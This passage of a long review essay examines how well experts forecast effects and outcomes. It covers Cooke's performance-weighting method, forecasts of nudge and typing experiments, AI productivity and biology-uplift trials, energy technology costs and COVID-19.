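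Robert Clemen raised the second problem in 2008. As Colson and Cooke describe it, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the missing question. The recalculated weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that chance would produce about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng then applied the approach to more studies and found an advantage over equal weights in a set of 28 but no significant difference in a set of 40.

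Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting experts by performance. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems better and gets four-fifths of the weight. The forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%.

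However, the example depends on the even split. If a fair coin landed heads seven times out of ten, the same procedure would favour the weighted forecast, although that forecast would do worse than a forecast of 50% on new tosses. The example is better evidence that the test is unreliable with few questions than that it always favours one side. Colson and Cooke also note that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

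Their own test uses 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the result, then averages over every possible split (45 splits for ten questions). Weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and weighting scored better in 42.

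This is good evidence that weighting improves the combined score. But on the questions kept back for scoring, the average calibration score was 0.43 with weights and 0.54 without, so weighting made calibration slightly worse. The combined score was still higher because the weighted distributions were much more informative. Cooke and colleagues reckon that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. A narrower range with worse calibration may suit someone choosing a best estimate, but it may not suit someone worried about a small chance of harm.

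Other measures partly address the circularity objection. Colson and Cooke report that Eggstaff and colleagues analysed 62 studies and found the weighted median closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. The number of predictions is misleading because they come from repeatedly splitting the same few hundred questions.

Calleo tested the method on simulated experts, using a separate measure of how accurate their quantiles were. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cut-off, the improvement was at most 6%, and in one setting the error rose slightly. This suggests that measuring performance is worthwhile, but that giving nearly all the weight to one or two experts loses much of the benefit.

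### Objections to the scores and weights

Critics including Clemen have also pointed out that the calibration score does not always reward honesty. If all ten of an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth, she scores at most 0.55, because a calibrated expert should miss about once. She could have scored 0.68 by deliberately getting one wrong. Colson and Cooke answer that the full score, with its cut-off, rewards honest answers in the long run. Ten questions are too few to count as a long run, but an expert would need to be very sure of her answers to exploit this.

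Bolger and Rowe, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), raised a more basic problem. As Williams (2020) summarises it in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, the weights are themselves uncertain, and equal weights avoid that uncertainty. A 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions shows how large the uncertainty can be. Choosing 13 of the 16 questions to set the weights can be done in 560 ways. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 resulting sets, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% of the total. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the weighting method in general and not any particular set of weights.

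Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are real or due to accidents, such as an expert being tired or getting questions that happened not to suit her. If accidents explained all the differences, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should change little. They therefore shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a randomly chosen real answer to every question. The real panel's average calibration score was above 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 panels, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

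Some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, at least within one set of questions. It doesn't follow that equal weighting can't be as good as weighting by performance, though Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does. Ten questions may be too few to show reliably which experts are better, and averaging unequal experts can still be more accurate than relying on a poor guess about who is best. Evidence that weights help has to come from the tests on held-back questions.

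Calleo's main criticism is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask for the same quantity in several places or years. Eight of the seed questions in the study of political violence asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. A worldwide surge in attacks that year could make a well-calibrated expert miss all eight. In Calleo's simulations, the score should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but with strongly related questions it rejected up to 68%.

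Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because some of the questions were related. This weakens the well-known finding that most experts are poorly calibrated. In 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If related questions halved the effective number of questions in every study, the figure would be 53%.

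### From seed questions to an effect without precedent

Nearly all of this evidence concerns seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge that accuracy is hard to measure when experts judge things on which no other data exist. Applying the results to a new law requires assuming that whoever does well on the seed questions will also estimate the law's effects well.

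Skill at estimating in one subject does not always carry over to another. In an early experiment, teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated and more informative than its students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside their field. Performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on technical ones. Analysts therefore choose seed questions as close as possible to the question of interest.

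For an effect without precedent, even the closest seed questions are about outcomes rather than effects. An analyst could ask tobacco experts for next year's smoking rate in Canada or the share of Australian smokers who buy cheap brands, then check their answers against official statistics. But an expert can predict these outcomes well by knowing the recent figures and extending the trend.

Seed questions are also a poor check on small probabilities, which often determine how confident we should be about the direction of an effect. If an expert gives ten separate policies a 1% chance each of backfiring, and the true chance is 12% for each, there is still a 28% chance that none of them backfires and her record looks perfect.

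Every expert can also be wrong about a new policy if it works through a mechanism that none of them considered. Seed questions about familiar quantities show which experts misjudge ordinary variation, but they don't test whether an expert can foresee an unfamiliar mechanism. An expert can therefore earn a high weight on the seed questions and still be as wrong as the others about the new policy.

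## Forecasts of experiments, compared with the results

Researchers test whether people can predict effects, and not only outcomes, by asking them to forecast the result of an unpublished trial from a description of the treatment. They then compare the forecasts with the effect the trial measured.

A forecast can rank treatments correctly and still misjudge the size of their effects. Suppose a tax office tests two reminder letters, which raise the share of people who pay on time by 1 and 3 percentage points. A forecaster who predicted 4 and 9 points got the direction of both effects and the ranking of the letters right, but her predictions were four and three times the measured effects. The tax office could have used her forecast to choose between the letters, but not to decide whether either was worth the cost of sending it.

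### Predicting effort in a typing task

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, used an online experiment with nearly 10,000 participants. Each person alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. They tested 18 ways of motivating participants, including payments, donations to charity and comparisons with other participants. Each group had about 550 people, enough to measure the effects precisely.

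They then showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the average scores under three rates of pay, including no pay, and asked them to forecast the other 15 average scores. Because the academics knew the average score without pay, each forecast implied an effect relative to no pay.

The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed the true score by 5% on average. Individual academics missed by 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. For some treatments most individuals were more accurate than the average forecast, but over all 15 their errors partly cancelled out. Averaging the forecasts of only five academics brought a large improvement.

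DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from students and from 762 online workers. Both groups predicted scores less accurately than the academics, and the online workers were much less accurate, but both ranked the treatments as well as the academics did. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was about 0.4 for a typical individual in any group. For the average forecast, it was 0.83 among academics and 0.95 among online workers. The online workers had misjudged how hard people would work in general, which made all their forecasts wrong without changing the order.

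Among the academics, expertise made no difference. Professors with more citations were, if anything, less accurate, and those who had written a paper on a treatment's topic did not forecast it any better. PhD students did at least as well as professors. When DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics who would forecast best, they predicted that expertise would help.

The task was unusually favourable to forecasters. The treatments differed by about one paragraph of instructions, and the three known results showed roughly how much effort people put in for money. Forecasters who predict the effects of a law that no country has tried don't have comparable results to work from.

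### Forecasts that are too large

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compares forecasts from 640 behavioural scientists with forecasts from simple rules. Three of the five data sets concern nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence behaviour. For those three, the rule was to predict no effect.

| | Gym visits | Flu vaccination | Trials by US nudge units |
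| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatments | 53 | 22 | 126 |
| Forecasters | 90 | 24 | 237 |
| Average forecast | 2.5 more visits a week | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Average result | 0.17 more visits a week | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Mean squared error, individual forecasts | 6.0 | 64 | 55 |
| Mean squared error, "no effect" | 0.03 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

The scientists were right that nudges work on average, but they overestimated the effects by factors of about 15, 2 and 3. The crude rule of forecasting zero could beat them because zero is closer to the true effect than any forecast more than twice its size.

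This seems to contradict the good results of DellaVigna and Pope. One difference is that Bowen scored individual forecasts instead of the average. Averaging would have helped the scientists, but they would still have done worse than a forecast of "no effect" in all three cases. If forecasts are too high by 2.32 gym visits on average, the mean squared error of the averaged forecast is at least 2.32², or 5.4. The same calculation gives at least 5.8 for the vaccination messages and 11.4 for the nudge units. The gap between the averaged forecast and "no effect" is small and uncertain for the vaccination messages.

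Bowen also reanalysed the typing experiment, using a rule that assumed people respond only to the amount of money on offer. The rule predicted scores for the other treatments from straight lines between the three known results. Individual economists did no better than this rule, and slightly but not significantly worse than a version that treated money for charity as equal to money for oneself. The average forecast probably would have beaten both versions. If averaging reduced squared errors in line with the fall from 8% to 5%, the economists' mean squared error would drop from about 50,000 to 19,500, compared with 35,000 for the better version of the rule.

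But averaging cannot remove optimism that forecasters share. Even in the typing experiment, the economists overestimated the psychological effects. They expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, and it lowered them by 25.

A forecast of "no effect" still doesn't help an organisation decide which nudge to try first, because it gives no direction of effect and ranks every treatment equally. Its success mainly shows that forecasters should start from much smaller effects.

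Bowen suggests several reasons for the optimism. Scientists mostly read published studies, which tend to exaggerate effects. People who doubt that nudges work may not choose to study them. A forecaster may also concentrate on the treatment and overlook other things that affect behaviour. For example, an encouraging message from a gym doesn't change a person's working hours or health, or the weather.

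Experience may reduce overestimation. In the nudge-unit data, scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated effects by 2.2 points, about 1.4 points less than those who had run none. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the most experienced scientists were still far too optimistic.

### A hundred projects on one platform

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers post descriptions of their studies and collect forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. These had received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects.

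The pattern is similar to that in the smaller studies. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good predictor of which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy.

People who said they were more confident tended to be less accurate. Vivalt (2025) attributes this result to a group of overconfident forecasters and notes that it differs from most earlier research. It also differs from the typing experiment, in which confident students and online workers were somewhat more accurate about scores. The evidence is a strong reason not to give confident experts extra weight, but it does not justify always distrusting them.

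Past accuracy is a better guide to who will forecast well. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they identified a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In the typing experiment, a forecaster's accuracy on a single treatment helped predict accuracy on the others, though much less among academics than among non-experts.

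An analyst can test experts directly on effects by using unpublished trials as seed questions. For a new tobacco law, she could ask about trials of health warnings or of messages that encourage smokers to quit. But she would need many trials to tell the experts' skill from luck.

### Accurate outcomes, wrong effects

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reviews 104 papers in which people forecast research findings. It begins with an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and recorded how many tried to return them. The table shows the percentage who tried.

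| | No money | $13 | $94 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 69 | 69 | 66 |
| Actual result | 39 | 57 | 66 |
| Forecast effect of the money | – | 0 | −3 |
| Actual effect of the money | – | +18 | +27 |

The economists exactly predicted the return rate for wallets containing $94, the largest amount. But they expected adding the $94 to lower the return rate slightly, and it raised the rate by 27 percentage points. They got the effect wrong because they overestimated the return rate for wallets without money. An analyst who used only the return rate for the $94 wallets as a seed question would have given the economists a perfect score.

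Evans and colleagues chose this example because it is striking, so it is weak evidence of how often forecasters get the direction wrong. Their wider results are more moderate. When they compared pairs of treatments that researchers had tested on the same outcome, some ways of combining forecasts picked the better treatment more often than guessing would.

In a preliminary version of the review, also called *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Toussaert and Imai compared average forecasts with results measured in standard deviations and found a correlation of only 0.28. This is much lower than the 0.77 in the typing experiment, perhaps because the studies covered many unrelated treatments and forecasters had no results from the same task to guide them. On average, the forecasts were too high by 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small error for a large effect but a serious one when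 the true effect is about 0.1.

Part of this apparent optimism may come from which studies researchers choose to have forecast. Evans and colleagues found that many researchers had collected forecasts only after seeing their own results. Those whose treatment did nothing have more reason to collect them, because a failure looks more interesting if experts expected success. If such studies are overrepresented, forecasts will seem too high even if people are unbiased about trials in general. Consistent with this, effects clustered more closely around zero in studies that had not registered their plans before the results and forecasts came in.

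Picking trials for their disappointing results cannot explain all the optimism. The scientists who forecast trials by nudge units each received 14 trials chosen at random, and their forecasts were still three times too large.

Forecasters are also too optimistic about effects that already have a precedent. In the preliminary review, they gave published findings a 55% chance of holding up when other researchers repeated the study, but 42% held up.

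### Hearing about a failed pilot

If forecasters are too optimistic because they lack information, a discouraging early result should make their forecasts more accurate. Political scientists tested this with a trial in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan. Members of the provincial assembly recorded telephone messages for their constituents, some with a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The messages did not improve voters' opinions of the politician or the government, either in a pilot with 1,200 households or in the full trial.

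The forecasters were 280 academics and policy researchers. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects, and they remained too optimistic even after learning that the pilot had found nothing.

Hearing about the pilot's failure first lowered people's forecasts of the share of households that would answer the politician's question by 8 percentage points. Those who said they did not know the research area well lowered their forecasts by 16 points, while those who called themselves familiar with it hardly changed theirs.

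The specialists' optimism was mistaken in this case, but ignoring a failed pilot can be reasonable. Researchers who go ahead with a larger trial may have fixed whatever went wrong, and a specialist may be better at guessing how. One trial cannot show how often specialists make this mistake, but the result fits the finding that expertise in a field does not improve forecasts.

### Averaging and shrinking

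DellaVigna and Vivalt propose averaging several people's forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters with a good record, and then shrinking the average to correct for the usual optimism.

Suppose five people forecast that a reminder letter will raise the share of taxpayers who pay on time by 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 percentage points. The average is 5. If the true effect is 5.5 points, the individual forecasts miss by 2.1 points on average, and the averaged forecast misses by 0.5. But if the true effect is 1 point, the individual forecasts miss by 4 points on average, and the averaged forecast also misses by 4, because all five forecasts are too high and their errors don't cancel.

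To shrink the forecast, the analyst needs a record of past forecasts and results. If *r* is the average result in past trials, *f* is the average forecast for them, and *b* is how much the results typically differed for each 1-point difference between forecasts, then

corrected forecast = *r* + *b* × (new forecast − *f*)

In the trials by nudge units, *f* was about 5 points and *r* about 1.6. If *b* is 0.4, the forecast of 5 points for the letter becomes 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 1. If the same people forecast 8 points for a second letter, the corrected forecast is 1.6 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.8. The second letter's forecast is still higher, but by 1.2 points instead of 3.

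Shrinking therefore improves estimates of effect size without changing the ranking, as long as *b* is positive and the analyst corrects every forecast in the same way. If forecasters cannot rank treatments at all, *b* is zero and every treatment gets the same corrected forecast, 1.6.

DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest using corrected forecasts to plan experiments. A researcher who expects an effect of 5 points may recruit too few people to detect one of 1.6 points. Detecting the smaller effect would take almost ten times as many participants, because the number required rises roughly with the square of the precision needed.

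For an effect without precedent, it is harder to decide which past trials to learn from. Experts on plain cigarette packaging gave a median forecast of a 1-point fall in smoking. Dividing by 2, the factor from the vaccination messages, gives 0.5 points, close to Chipty's later estimate of 0.55. Dividing by 3, the factor from the nudge units, gives 0.3, and dividing by 15, the factor from the gym study, gives less than 0.1. An analyst who chose the first factor after reading Chipty's analysis would be relying on hindsight, because there was no clear reason beforehand to prefer any of the three.

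DellaVigna and colleagues found that forecasts also depend on the limits of the response slider. A correction based on one format may therefore not suit another.

### AI tools and experienced programmers

Most of these treatments resembled ones researchers had already tested. The effect of a new technology is closer to one without precedent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial tested how AI tools affected 16 programmers working on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

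The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each task. They also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, and paid them more for more accurate forecasts. The table shows the expected and actual change in the time a task took.

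| | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' average forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning specialists' average forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the increase in time taken ran from 2% to 39%, so the direction of the effect was fairly clear but its size was uncertain. Every group of forecasters got the direction wrong. Three-quarters of the economists expected AI to reduce the time taken by at least 26%, although at least one expected a large increase. None of the machine-learning specialists predicted an increase, so a prior based only on their best guesses would have excluded the actual result.

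Shrinking the economists' forecast of 39% by two-thirds, in line with the nudge trials, would have reduced the error, but the resulting 13% saving would still have been in the wrong direction. The analyst would have needed a wide range around that figure to allow for an increase.

The forecasts were consistent with earlier studies. In two experiments, AI had made programmers 56% and 21% faster, but on artificial tasks. METR's programmers worked on large projects they already knew very well, averaging over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with the projects, the projects' size and unreliable AI output all contributed to the slowdown. The forecasters knew about the projects and the programmers' experience, so they may have recognised the difference from earlier studies without realising that it was large enough to reverse the effect.

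The programmers predicted reasonably well which tasks AI would help with most, but were wrong about how much it would help overall. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown was greater where they expected less help. The online workers in the typing experiment also had a reasonable idea of the order but were wrong about the general level.

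After using the tools for weeks, they still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They got no feedback on how long the same tasks would have taken without it, so experience alone did not correct their mistake.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

The first trial's result applies to tools from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had changed task times by −18% for the original programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero.

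METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could do in two hours but that would take the programmer twenty, in case they were assigned to be done without AI. Leaving out such tasks makes AI seem less useful than it is. Lower pay may have discouraged other programmers from joining, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

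METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers in early 2026 were likely benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence on how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. This is further evidence that programmers could rank tasks by how much AI would help, but it uses the same incomplete set of tasks.

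Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made them about three times as fast. They estimated that the value of their work had increased less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The survey covered a much wider range of work than the trials. But the first trial had shown that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, so a survey cannot replace a control group.

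The economists' forecast was wrong about the tools in the trial but may be right about later ones. By the time researchers have measured the effect of a fast-changing technology, few people may still use the version they tested. A forecast therefore has to specify the version and the date so that readers can tell whether it was wrong or just early.

### Novices with and without AI models

Another trial tested whether AI models helped people with little laboratory experience complete biology tasks. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran it with 153 people for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. The main measure was the share who completed a set of three core tasks.

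Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both shares. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns of the table are derived from the first two.

| | Internet only | With AI models | Difference in points | Ratio |
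| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' estimates were closest to the actual shares, and the virologists' were furthest from them. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than knowledge of the subject, but they caution against firm conclusions from one trial. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

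The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they were closer than the superforecasters on the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists were wrong mainly about the baseline, as the economists were about the wallets.

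The effect is uncertain because so few participants succeeded. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes the 15 points that the forecasters expected. But Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecast ratio of 2.3. The trial therefore shows that the forecasters expected far too many successes with AI models, but it cannot rule out that AI roughly doubles a small chance of success.

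The result also leaves open whether AI helped or hindered people. Those with AI models did slightly better on four of five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance that it helped at all. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The forecasters may still have been right that AI helped, even if they were wrong about how much.

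Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results and each other's forecasts. They forecast a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was a 7% success rate for the group with AI, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. Their forecasts had moved close to the trial's 5.2% and to one another. But the trial's figure came from four successes among 77 participants, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, and the models were improving. The forecasters' agreement may reflect the trial result they had all just seen more than any knowledge of the new models.

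### Effects that trials do not reach

A trial estimates an effect with some error. In a trial as small as Active Site's, chance may make a poor forecast look good or a good one look poor. Large collections of trials reduce this problem when we judge forecasters in general, but not when we judge an expert who has forecast only two or three.

Most trials are also short. The forecasts and results for the gym programmes covered four weeks, but some of the programmes would need to change habits for years to improve anyone's health. The effect of plain cigarette packs on children would take many years to show up fully in adult smoking. Someone who is good at predicting a message's effect within a month may be no better than others at predicting such slow effects.

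Forecasters' accuracy also depends on what researchers choose to test. A new reminder letter has hundreds of predecessors, so a forecaster can do fairly well by assuming a small effect like theirs. Researchers cannot randomly assign half of a country's people to a national law that works partly through prices, social customs or the behaviour of companies. Forecasters did badly in both of the AI trials, which were less familiar, but two trials are too few to show that accuracy falls as novelty increases.

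The conditions are in some ways unfair to the experts. Surveys on the Social Science Prediction Platform often take only 5 to 20 minutes, and respondents do not make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them, as they would in a full elicitation. METR asked its outside experts for single figures, so they could not show how unsure they were. A careful elicitation might do better, especially at giving wide enough ranges, but these studies did not test one.

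Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning that AI had helped novices less than expected, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Those who had predicted the trial best went from 0.18% to 0.10%. But even accurate forecasts of what novices would do in eight weeks are only indirect evidence of skill at judging the probability of such a rare event, and no trial can measure that probability.

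## Elicitations on climate, energy costs and epidemics, and what followed

Governments and their advisers have used elicitation on questions too large for a trial, and some of the answers are now old enough to compare with events. Most of these answers are forecasts of an outcome, such as the cost of solar power in a given year or the number of deaths in an epidemic, rather than estimates of an effect. An outcome also depends on other events in the meantime, so a forecast can be wrong even if the expert judged every effect correctly.

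### What energy would cost

A government deciding whether to fund research on carbon capture wants to know how much the research would lower its cost. In elicitations on energy, researchers therefore often ask experts to estimate future costs under several levels of public spending. The difference between an expert's answers is her estimate of the effect of the extra money. But only one level of spending happens, so researchers can check at most one of her answers, which isn't enough to check the difference.

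In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared elicited forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They also tested four models that extend past trends. These models assume that costs fall by a constant percentage either each year (Moore's law) or each time total installed capacity doubles (Wright's law).

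The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' medians were too high for five of the six, even though no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

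The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. The comparison covers only six technologies, and one unexpected wave of subsidies could have made several of them cheaper at once.

Wright's law shows how such a wave can make a cost forecast too high. Suppose each doubling of capacity cuts a technology's cost by 20%. One doubling lowers a cost of 100 to 80, and three lower it to 51. An expert who knows the 20% exactly but expects one doubling instead of three will forecast a cost more than 50% too high, because she underestimated how much governments and companies would build. Meng and colleagues think changes of this sort, driven by policy and by social and market forces, probably explain why nearly all the forecasts were too high.

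Experts do revise their views. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power had become cheaper much faster than experts predicted in 2015, and that a new panel's cost forecasts in 2020 were about half the old ones. But experts' ranges may still be too narrow. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies and found that the elicited ranges were generally narrower than those from models. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many published projections from all kinds of methods are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

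Experts may be making the opposite mistake about geothermal power. In 2024 the International Energy Agency used an elicitation to project that its cost could fall by up to 80% by 2035. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) examined the costs of 206 plants built over seven decades and found that costs had risen by about 20% with each doubling of world capacity (90% interval 3% to 41%), partly because developers used the best sites first.

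The optimism rests partly on new drilling methods, so the old plants may be a poor analogue, but an 80% fall in costs still requires very fast learning or very fast growth. The United States had the best record of the seven countries that Mueller and colleagues examined, with costs falling 18% each time capacity doubled. At that rate, capacity would have to grow about 275-fold to bring costs down by 80%, although a new technology starts from a small base. Mueller and colleagues also had experts rate features that affect how fast a technology improves, such as its complexity and how much each plant has to be customised. They concluded that the new methods are unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as other renewables have, though neither their forecast nor the optimistic one can be tested yet.

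Forecasting new technologies with trend models is difficult too. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, several defensible models gave substantially different forecasts from the same learning rate. The models differed in their assumptions about, for example, whether a factory in one country benefits from experience at plants built in another.

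### Britain's first pandemic year

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey that put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020, about two weeks after Britain went into lockdown. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Journalists were asking such experts the same questions every day, though no government commissioned the survey.

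Everyone gave a best estimate and then a range with a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The table compares the experts with the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

| | Actual figure | Experts' median | Experts' ranges containing it | Numerate public's median | Their ranges containing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 25,000 | 16% |
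| UK infections in 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 800,000 | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 42% | 30 | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 30 | 27% |

On average, 1.8 of each expert's four ranges contained the actual figure, when three should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about twice as wide.

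That calculation treats each expert as a separate test, but they were all forecasting the same pandemic. Suppose every expert had an identical, well-judged view of the year ahead and gave the same 75% range for deaths. In one year out of four, the outcome would fall outside that range and every expert would miss, although none was overconfident. The four questions add little independent evidence because they are closely connected. For example, Recchia and colleagues had to calculate the number of infections from deaths and an estimated fatality rate. They also point out that asking for a best estimate first can make people's ranges too narrow.

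Other studies make overconfidence the likelier explanation. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges came from 27 studies, mostly of professionals judging questions in their own fields, and in every study fewer than 90% of them contained the true value. But a study of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that the analysts were too cautious, perhaps because their superiors held them to account.

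In mid-March 2020, 18 specialists in modelling epidemics forecast the number of reported American Covid-19 cases, and their ranges were too narrow. The pooled 80% range for 22 March, less than a week away, was 7,061 to 24,180, and the actual number was 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. They did better at forecasting American deaths for the whole of 2020, with a range that extended to 1.2 million and contained the actual number, 379,705.

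Experts can also be too pessimistic about epidemics. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published best-case forecasts were higher than the final death toll. A correction based on the errors in one of these two epidemics would have made forecasts of the other worse, so the main lesson is to widen the range of a forecast.

Knowledge of the subject helped in the British survey. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of two to three on each question, and the typical numerate member of the public by a factor of three to eight. Expertise made little difference in forecasts of experiments. It may have helped more in the survey partly because the experts had already seen early estimates of the fatality rate, which would have helped with two of the questions. Practice at forecasting may substitute for knowledge of the subject. Recchia and colleagues mention that users of the forecasting website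 Metaculus seem to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several pandemic questions. But the modellers were closer on American deaths in 2020, with a median forecast in early May of 256,000, compared with 197,000 on Metaculus.

### Deaths are not the effect of a lockdown

Ministers needed to know how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but the survey asked the British experts how many people would die by the end of the year, without specifying what restrictions would be in force. An expert might have answered 30,000 because she expected a long lockdown, or because she thought the virus would fade without one.

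Suppose she expected 30,000 deaths with the restrictions and 130,000 without them, an effect of 100,000 lives saved. About 75,000 people died. If 175,000 would have died without restrictions, she was exactly right about the effect and wrong only about how severe the epidemic would be. If 130,000 would have died, the restrictions saved 55,000 people and she overestimated the effect by about 80%. We can't tell which is true from the death toll, because it is the same in both cases. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, as researchers did for plain cigarette packaging.

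An expert who overestimates both the severity of an epidemic and the effect of a lockdown may also predict the number of deaths perfectly, because the two errors cancel out. Good or bad scores on outcomes are therefore weaker evidence of how well experts estimate effects than they seem.

### How much the ice sheets will add to the sea

Planners who design sea walls need to know how high the sea could rise, including unlikely but disastrous possibilities. The largest uncertainty is how the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will respond to warming. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, attribute this uncertainty partly to a shortage of observations covering the full range of ice sheet behavior.

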